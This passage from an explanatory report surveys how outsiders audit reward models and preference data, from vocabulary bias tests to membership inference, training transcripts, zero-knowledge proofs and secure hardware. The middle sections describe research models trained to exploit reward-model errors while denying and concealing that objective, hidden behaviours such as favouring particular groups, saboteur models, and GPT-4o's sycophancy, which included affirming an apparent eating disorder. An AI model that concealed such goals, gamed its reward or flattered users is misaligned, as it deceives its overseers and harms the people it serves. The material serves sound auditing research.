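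The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They treated the log ratio of Llama's and Gemma's probabilities as an implicit reward, as in DPO. A plain log ratio gives too much weight to words that neither model would use. If Gemma gives a word a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the log ratio is still 6.9. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" then ranked first of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol.

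The strongest evidence came from retraining. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings, and tested them every 1,000 steps. With the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork data set, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. The amount of data mattered more than its source. With 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap mostly disappeared. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after about 100,000 comparisons.

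When two reward models learn from the same labels, the labels can't explain how the models differ, but they may explain what the models have in common. For example, the "LOVE" and "freedom" models were trained on the same preference data, and both gave low scores to words for groups of people. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in rejected answers, which would make the data responsible. But both starting models had also learned from large amounts of web text, which could have given them the same bias. To find out, auditors would have to retrain one starting model on the data with and without the suspect comparisons, which they can't do when the developer withholds the data.

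The retraining experiment was also limited to small models, one-word answers and two kinds of value. Its two preference data sets had no comparisons in common, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the answers being compared. It still contradicts an assumption, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick identified in 2023, that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training data. Malik and colleagues also found that the starting model affects a reward model's ability. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at mathematics than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whereas performance on safety and factuality depended more on the preference data.

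An auditor can repeat part of this work without the preference data if the developer names a public starting model. They can ask it and the reward model the same questions and check whether the starting model already has the reward model's bias. If it does, the bias probably didn't originate with the labellers, although their choices may have strengthened it.

### The case for releasing reward models

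Outsiders have run these tests mostly on reward models from academic groups and smaller developers. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have also released reward models, so Christian and colleagues went too far when they wrote in 2025 that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly done so. Frick and colleagues had already tested Nvidia's, and the Allen Institute released several with RewardBench 2. Google and Anthropic appear among the leaders in that benchmark's published rankings only through chat models acting as judges. The reward models behind the most widely used chatbots remain private, and the biases of public ones may not carry over to them.

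Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue for open or partly open releases of reward models because the reward model is where a developer turns people's judgements into a training target. Companies and outsiders test finished chatbots heavily, and an outsider can find a flaw in a closed chatbot just by using it. Outsiders can't test a private reward model this way, even though the developer may reuse it to train the next chatbot. Reward models are also simpler to test, because they output a number rather than text that someone has to interpret.

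Lambert had earlier asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models through an API. In Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, he guessed that the companies either expected no interest or feared that competitors would use the scores to copy their models. He thought that opening the reward models would put the companies' intellectual property at less risk than opening the chatbots had, whose answers other developers were already using as training data. He probably understated the risk, because a competitor with unlimited access could have the reward model label any number of answer pairs and get much of the benefit of the private preference data without paying labellers.

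Limited access would reduce that risk and still allow most of these audits. Agreement tests and paired tests need only a few thousand scores, and a search of Gemma's whole vocabulary needs about 256,000 per question. The search for longer answers needs the weights, because its algorithm uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to swap. The developer of a policy trained with DPO could allow the same tests by publishing the starting model and β along with the policy's weights.

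## Auditing a deployed model when the reward model is also withheld

Outsiders can't test the reward models behind most widely used chatbots. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases of a public reward model, and found that the reward model often favoured answers with redundant spaces. An auditor who has only the chatbot must infer such biases from the chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. The auditor can't tell from the recipe alone which of three explanations is right. The reward model may have scored chocolate highly, or the demonstrations may have contained a lot of it. The chatbot may also have learned from its training text that reward models score chocolate highly, and now produce whatever they are said to score highly.

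*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes an experiment on the last of these. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained such a model and had four teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

### The auditing game

The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote fake paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study, and the researchers continued Haiku's pretraining on these documents. This gave the model the information, but it exploited the errors only about as often as the original Haiku did.

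The researchers then fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the errors, and ran reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made the same 47. Afterwards the model also exploited the other five errors more often, although neither stage had rewarded them. One of the 47 errors was that reward models supposedly gave very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included hostile questions designed to expose the objective, so the finished model usually denied having it.

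In a further test, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new, invented error in reward models, and asked about a different article. The finished model was more likely to adopt the new habit when the article said reward models preferred it than when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. The original Haiku showed almost no such difference. Without the fake documents, the same later training produced much less of this behaviour. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had the objective of pleasing reward models. They mean only that it acts consistently with that goal in many settings, including new ones.

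Three of the teams received the model's weights and a large sample of training data. The data included about 70,000 fine-tuning examples, about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning and 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About 450 of these sequences (0.01%) came from the fake documents, but the teams didn't know this. The fourth team could only query the model through an API. None of the teams received the simulated reward model.

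Each team had to explain why the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five unrewarded errors, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To be correct, a report had to attribute the behaviour to the reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours until discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
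| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Internal features and questioning | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but used only queries and data | Questioning and searching the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No discovery | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which are simpler, secondary networks that break a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. To work out what a feature represents, people read the training text on which it is most active. The one researcher who solved the game for Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially worrying behaviours and went through the features active at the end of the sentence. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that was most active on the fake documents.

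Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its oddities. It found a feature that was active when an answer suddenly changed course, such as to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of them led to 44 fine-tuning examples that still contained markers from a hidden planning section, which the organizers had meant to remove. The team used these markers in its questions and uncovered more oddities. When it listed the oddities in a single prompt, a feature for reward-model errors was the eighth most active.

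Team 3, which had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, collected hundreds of answers whose opening words it had written. Some of the answers mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but it accidentally found a fake document first. It had looked up an invented person's name from one of the reinforcement-learning answers, and the language model that wrote the documents happened to use the same name often. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

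Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. The team noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy on average, but couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that Anthropic had trained each oddity directly. The fine-tuning data would have helped rule this out, because it contained no examples of one of the oddities, poems that end by discussing themselves.

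### How much the data contributed

All three successful teams identified the cause by finding the fake documents. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, says access to the training data "proved crucial", but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The game can't isolate the value of the data, because the successful teams also had the weights. With only four teams, chance could also explain the result. If access made no difference and three of the four teams were going to succeed anyway, the team without data would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

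Teams 1 and 2 were also less independent than they appear in the table, because they began as a single team. One auditor in New York found the fake documents before most of the team in California had woken up, and the organizers then split the team so the others could continue without knowing the answer. The 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest member of a larger group, so a typical auditor with the same access would probably take longer.

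Teams 3 and 4 make the fairest comparison, since both only queried the model. The team with data succeeded in 10 researcher-hours, while the team without it failed after more than 70. This is the game's best evidence that data helps, but the teams also had different members, and outsiders may have known less about how Anthropic trains its models.

Team 4 failed, although querying the model could have revealed the answer. When the researchers asked the model directly about the Oxford study, it described the study and listed all 52 errors. Through queries alone, Team 3 had learned that the study existed. Team 4 never found the right question to ask, and the data would have made its search much shorter.

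The game provides less evidence about how useful the weights are on their own, because no team had them without the data. Even studying the model's internal features required data, since the teams trained their autoencoders on the supplied text, including the fake documents, and needed the same text to interpret the features. Marks and colleagues later tried a simple search for training text similar in meaning to a query. When the query was the sentence that Team 1 had given the model, the 20th result was a fake document. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

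The weights did help with a harder version of the problem. Searching the data with an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, mostly finds other recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe, so an auditor could use them to trace the recipe to the documents. With the weights, an auditor can also strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic presents this as proof that the features caused the model to add the chocolate, but the paper's claim is more cautious. For some errors, the features seemed to suppress the behaviour they should have promoted, and the method worked well only with settings an auditor might not have thought to use.

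Data access was unusually useful in this game because the fake documents stated the secret explicitly. Ordinary preference data contains no description of the labellers' biases. An auditor who suspects that labellers rewarded agreement would have to find pairs in which only one answer agrees with the user, and count how often labellers chose it. If they chose it in 58% of 2,000 such pairs (invented numbers), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 60%, which is clear evidence that labellers chose the agreeing answer more often than not. The auditor would still need to check whether the agreeing answers were better in other ways, and whether this pattern affected the policy. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would be useful on real pretraining data.

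### A rebuild that questioning could not expose

Marks and colleagues also tested two ways around the model's concealment training, which had covered only its answers as an assistant. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 11 of 900 samples (1.2%) disclosed information about the reward-model errors. When they had it continue a text describing an assistant in the third person, 57 of 500 (11.4%) did. These rates are low, but an auditor can read hundreds of samples and needs only one good clue.

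In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that better concealment training can stop both techniques from working. They rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They used the same fake documents but replaced the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they generated several answers and paired the two that exploited the most errors with the two that exploited the fewest. This model also learned to exploit five errors that they had left out of the DPO data. They then used a second round of DPO to train it to prefer answers that kept the secret over answers that disclosed it.

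Before the second round, both techniques produced text that mentioned reward models. Afterwards the rates fell to nearly zero, but the researchers took only 100 samples with each technique. That is too few to rule out the original rate of 1.2%, because a technique that still worked that often would produce no disclosures in about 30% of such tests. A technique that still worked 11.4% of the time would almost never produce such a result. An automated questioner also failed in nearly all of its 100 attempts, even when the researchers told it which errors to ask about.

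One internal feature, identified with an autoencoder, was active when the model gave unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote, and also when it processed the fake documents. Another group had trained the autoencoder on the ordinary Llama model, without the fake documents. This is encouraging for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data.

But the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for. In the ordinary Llama model, the feature mostly responds to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who saw it among the 20 most active features might easily have dismissed it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the secret.

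### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors without training data in a larger, more systematic experiment. The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to disclose it. The combinations produced 56 models.

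The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each of 13 setups 16 times on every model. None of the setups gave the agent any training data.

The most useful tools relied on three questioning techniques: the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, the model writes the user's messages, or the model continues plain text outside the chat format. These techniques hardly helped when the auditing agent had to write each input itself, but helped a great deal when a second language model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

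| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with many automatic inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many automatic inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with many automatic inputs | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
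| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these tools except the last are black-box, but they require control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. A developer can grant this control without releasing the weights. In some cases it partly makes up for missing data. One of the models favoured Anthropic researchers, and when the agent had it write user messages, many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in its training conversations had. The agent used that clue to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

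Internal tools helped mainly with the easier models. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but with the stronger method they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 runs, and two of the automatic questioning tools raised it to 15.

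The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Training on human feedback also uses examples of answers rather than written descriptions of a behaviour, so these models are probably a better guide to real chatbots than the ones trained on documents. However, they may be harder to audit than real chatbots, because developers don't normally train chatbots to hide a specific habit.

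The agent often failed even when it had the evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never used it. When Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy. After the adjustment towards honesty, models often falsely confessed to bad behaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one would probably avoid some of these mistakes.

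These success rates can't be compared directly with the results of the auditing game. In AuditBench the agent only had to name a behaviour, while the human teams also had to explain its cause. The agent could also succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the experiment doesn't measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. A smaller test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), did include harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

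### The flattering GPT-4o update

A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows these problems in a deployed model. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the instructions placed before each conversation) that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

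Outsiders noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy just by chatting with it. A user on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that it was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a more serious case that Bloomberg reported, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and ChatGPT supplied them. AuditBench's agent also found flattery reliably through ordinary chat, because it appears in most conversations.

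Outsiders can also measure sycophancy systematically by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions, including some in which the user is plainly wrong, and counting how often each version agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other problems a few months later, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. But auditors can run such tests only while a version is available, and OpenAI withdrew the April update within days.

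The cause was much harder to find from outside. New demonstrations, a new reward signal or a different system prompt could each have made the chatbot more flattering. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" and, in a later note (Willison, 2025), welcomed the fuller account that OpenAI published on May 2.

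In that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that users' votes can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

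This could happen without a fault in either signal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' votes scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 80% for the primary signal and 20% for the votes, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. Training would then push the policy toward flattery, even though neither signal had changed. An auditor who had both reward models but not their weights would miss this reversal.

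OpenAI had all of this information and still released the update. Its routine behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Access to the data and reward signals made it possible to explain the problem afterwards, but didn't lead OpenAI to test for it before release.

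Different questions about the update would require different kinds of access:

| Question | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Did the new version flatter users more than the old one? | Queries to both versions |
| Did the model itself change, or only the system prompt? | Both sets of weights, or queries to both versions under the same system prompt |
| Did users' votes favour flattery? | The votes, with the answers they refer to |
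| Did the votes outweigh the primary signal? | Scores from every reward signal, and its weight in the total |
| Would the new version have flattered users without the votes? | The data, code and computing power to retrain it without them |

OpenAI doesn't report a retraining experiment of the last kind. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that the votes had "likely" amplified the shift, so the explanation is an informed hypothesis that outsiders can't test.

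## Testing claims about withheld data

Auditors can still test some claims about withheld data. An auditor who has a copy of some records can sometimes tell whether a model was trained on them, and a willing developer can let others verify a claim without handing over the data.

### Membership inference on preference records

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works when training changes the model's probabilities more for the records it saw than for similar ones it didn't. For preference data, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared the trained model with its starting model on both answers in a record:

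score = π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) − π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)

The ratios are the ones in DPO's implicit reward, without the logarithm. In the example of the panicking user, they were 8 for the warm reply and 0.25 for the blunt one, so the score is 7.75. The auditor sets a threshold and counts every record that scores above it as a member of the training data. To choose the threshold, the auditor can check how high records score when the developer can't have used them.

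The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose a labelling company tests 10,000 of its old comparisons against a released model, and the developer used 100 of them. With a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% (invented numbers), the test flags 60 members and 495 non-members, so 89% of the flagged comparisons are non-members. With a stricter threshold, the rates might be 10% and 0.1%. The test would then miss most of the members, but about half of the flagged comparisons would be members (10 members and about 10 non-members).

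Researchers often summarize a test by its AUROC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Feng and colleagues tested models trained on two public data sets, one from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and one made from IMDB film reviews. The chosen text is the answer with more votes in the first and the more positive text in the second. The table gives the AUROC for whole records.

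| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The test worked well on DPO models trained on Stack Exchange but barely worked on PPO models, probably because only DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A low score for a PPO model is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use a particular record. Testing the reward model might still show that the record was used, but Feng and colleagues tested only the policies.

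They attribute the weak IMDB results to the task being easy. Mistral learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones with over 90% accuracy within a fifth of its first pass through the data, so it treated new pairs much like the ones it had trained on. If that is right, the test should work best on labels that a model can't predict from the rest of the data, such as those that reflect one labeller's unusual tastes.

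Like DPO's implicit reward, the score can't be calculated with only black-box access, so the test can't be used on most commercial chatbots. However, the reference doesn't have to be the exact starting model. When Feng and colleagues used OpenLLaMA 3B as the reference for the 7B model on Stack Exchange, the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. They report no true positive rates at low false positive rates, so their results don't show how many of the labelling company's accusations would be right.

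A test that is weak on single records can still help show whether a developer trained on a whole collection. Suppose the company scores 1,000 of its comparisons and 1,000 similar ones that the developer never had. If the developer used none of the company's comparisons, the AUROC should be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.013. Mistral's 0.56 on IMDB would be more than four standard errors above 0.5. Finding similar enough comparisons is difficult, though. If the second set is newer or covers other topics, the scores could differ for that reason alone.

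### Prompts used with automatic checkers

When a program checks the answers, the training data contains prompts but no chosen and rejected answers to compare. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a prompt was in the training set by comparing the model's behaviour before and after training. They had both versions answer the prompt several times, then measured how often each was correct and how far the probabilities had moved. A simple classifier combined these measurements into a score.

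The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the test found 7–15% of the members (the examples that were in the training data). Older methods adapted to the same task found less than 2%. One measurement, the trained model's success rate, separated members from non-members fairly well on average, but in one setup it found almost no members at the 0.1% false positive rate. A test with a good AUROC can therefore still be useless for accusing anyone of training on particular data.

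The 0.1% figure is somewhat doubtful because the results cover only 508 prompts per model. If about half were non-members, the test made no false accusations among some 250 prompts, which is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, the labelling company would wrongly flag 99 records to find at most 15 members. The researchers also trained for up to 60 passes through the prompts, and the test did little better than chance early in training. It would probably work less well on a model whose developer used each prompt only a few times.

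Results also depended on whether the model still had something to learn from a prompt. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for prompts that both versions always solved, and between 0.77 and 0.94 for prompts where training changed the success rate or both versions succeeded only some of the time.

An auditor needs the released weights, the weights from just before reinforcement learning (or something close to them), and a working checker. In the main experiments, the auditor also had examples of known members and non-members from the same source. When the auditor used other, well-chosen public data instead, the AUROC could still exceed 0.7. Liu and colleagues say the method doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences, where an auditor has no checker.

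### Recovering training data from a finished model

Membership inference only works on records the auditor already has. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of its training data a model would reproduce unprompted. They collected a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developer had published its training data. They then searched the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text.

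The number of copies found depended heavily on the measure of similarity. Comparing texts by matching characters turned up almost no copies. Comparing them with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, turned up at least ten times as many. In one case, OLMo 2 produced an arithmetic question from the training set with the same numbers and the same correct option but different wrong options. The character measure gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while the embedding measure gave 0.99.

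Many texts of the same kind resemble one another, so part of this similarity is not due to memorization. When Barbero and colleagues used a more neutral starting point that didn't steer OLMo 2 towards its fine-tuning data, the average similarity to the nearest training example was still 0.86, compared with 0.89 for their method. The model also reproduced some training examples much more closely than others, particularly those resembling text from earlier stages of training.

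The researchers also found verbatim copies of questions from reinforcement learning. This was unexpected because that stage rewards the model's answers and doesn't train it to write the questions. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO and an automatic checker, the probability of generating some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

The recovered material was useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 recovered texts and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on recovered texts scored higher on school mathematics (78% against 74%), lower on competition mathematics (17% against 21%) and much lower on following instructions (50% against 66%). These results don't prove that the texts were copies, because training on a capable model's outputs usually helps even if none of them match its training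 data.

The method has considerable limits for an auditor. The researchers could recognize copies only because they had the original data, and without that data nobody can tell a memorized record from one the model made up. Like the questioning techniques in AuditBench, the method also requires control over the conversation format. The experiment did not target OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs, so it does not measure how often a model reveals which answer a labeller rejected.

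### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with a known reward that penalized toxic text. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic examples higher than toxic ones, treating the non-toxic examples as the trained model's behaviour and the toxic ones as the starting model's.

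The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This was slightly better than the original reward. An exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so the improvement is a reason for caution. The researchers knew they were looking for toxicity and chose their examples accordingly, so the recovered rewards may have learned to recognize toxicity from those examples and little from the policy.

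Retraining was a more relevant test. The smaller model had a 12.4% chance of producing toxic text before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on a recovered one. For the larger model the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so the original training had little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. Of the 60 rewards they fitted for the smaller model, they compared eight that all classified sentences well. Some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the candidates, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular developer rewarded cannot simply choose one.

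*IR³* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a reward model to pick out the trained policy's answer from among the starting model's answers. It needs only samples from both models, not their probabilities, but according to the paper it leaves the same ambiguity. Even a perfect method would recover only the total reward. For the flattering version of GPT-4o, that total would combine users' votes with the primary signal, and an auditor could not separate the two from the total alone.

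### Fingerprints and training transcripts

An auditor can ask a cooperating developer for proof. The kind that takes the least computation uses a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its preference data before training and keep the data private. If it later shows an auditor the file, the auditor can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed. This takes one pass through the data, a trivial amount of computation compared with training.

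A developer can also hash each record separately and combine the hashes into one, so that it can later reveal a few records and prove they belonged to the set. Before hashing, it must add a secret random string to each record. Otherwise, anyone who knew the prompt and both answers could hash the record with each of the two possible labels and see which one matched.

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that the developer trained on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor judges whether that data produced the model's weights.

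Their protocol uses the data's hash to set the random seed for training, which determines the initial weights and the order of the records. If the developer altered even one record afterwards, the order would change and the checkpoints would no longer match it. The auditor can check the match because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Each checkpoint should therefore be better at predicting the records that the developer claims to have used just before it. If a checkpoint looks suspicious, the auditor retrains the model from the previous one and compares the weights.

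Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Checking 1% of the records added 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any retraining. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs or contained invented checkpoints. They were less effective at detecting secret additions. When the researchers added undisclosed text to one of GPT-2's 18 training segments, the memory test missed it because the auditor can't test for records nobody has mentioned. A jump in the weights revealed the segment, and retraining confirmed it. A modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected.

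The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the policy writes its answers during training and nobody can hash them in advance. Reward models and DPO policies learn from fixed data, so parts of the protocol might work for them, but Choi and colleagues tested only pretraining. The auditor would also have to verify the model that a reward model starts from, because the developer could have trained it on undisclosed comparisons.

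### Zero-knowledge proofs

Choi and colleagues' auditor sees everything the developer wants to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes commitments, which work much like hashes, to the data and the weights, and then a proof that a stated calculation connects them. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or weights. Anyone can check it quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

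Proofs for small networks came first. *zkDL* (2023) covers training steps in an eight-layer network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead proposes having a third party rerun the training. It also reports the computational overhead of an earlier proof for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work for language models by using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only how the finished model scores on a given text, not the training steps. They also report the computational overhead of Kaizen, another system for proving training steps.

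| System | What the proof covers | Size of the test | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One pass through the data | 262,144 records | 72 seconds, including training |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million parameters, 64 records | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs | One LoRA training step | 2,048 tokens | 17 seconds |
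| zkLLMPoT | Score on given text | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The two systems with 10 million parameters are probably too different for their times to be compared, since they prove the training of different kinds of network. Total proving time depends on the number of steps as well as the time for each. One pass through 200,000 preference pairs, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps. At Kaizen's speed, the proofs would take 33 days for a network 800 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. LoRA looks more practical. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about two days, and the final proof is 4.1 megabytes and takes under a fifth of a second to check. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims proofs of the whole LoRA process for models with billions of parameters. However, these proofs cover only the LoRA stage, not how the developer trained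 the underlying model.

Other systems prove a weaker claim to save time. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answer to a claimed data set without proving each training step. zkLLMPoT proves nothing about the data, but it could help with some of the audits described earlier. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. Liang and colleagues suggest using this to prove the model's loss on one suspect record. A company could then support a membership test on a closed model without releasing its weights. In principle, a developer could prove a private reward model's scores on an auditor's paired tests in the same way. The reported times are for the main operations measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

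### Running an auditor's code in secured hardware

An auditor may want to study the data itself, for example to count how often labellers chose the answer that agreed with the user. A trusted execution environment, a secured part of a computer's hardware that the operator can't look into, can allow this without giving the auditor a copy. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor encrypts the memory and signs a report containing a hash of the code it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check the report to learn which program is running.

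In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such an environment to test a private model. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the auditor supplies encrypted code and test questions, and neither sees the other's material. The environment outputs one overall result and a signed statement identifying the model and test that produced it.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's secured processors. It generated about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to cut the cost difference to about fivefold. Counting labels would be much cheaper than running a model,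 so cost shouldn't be the main obstacle to studying preference data this way.

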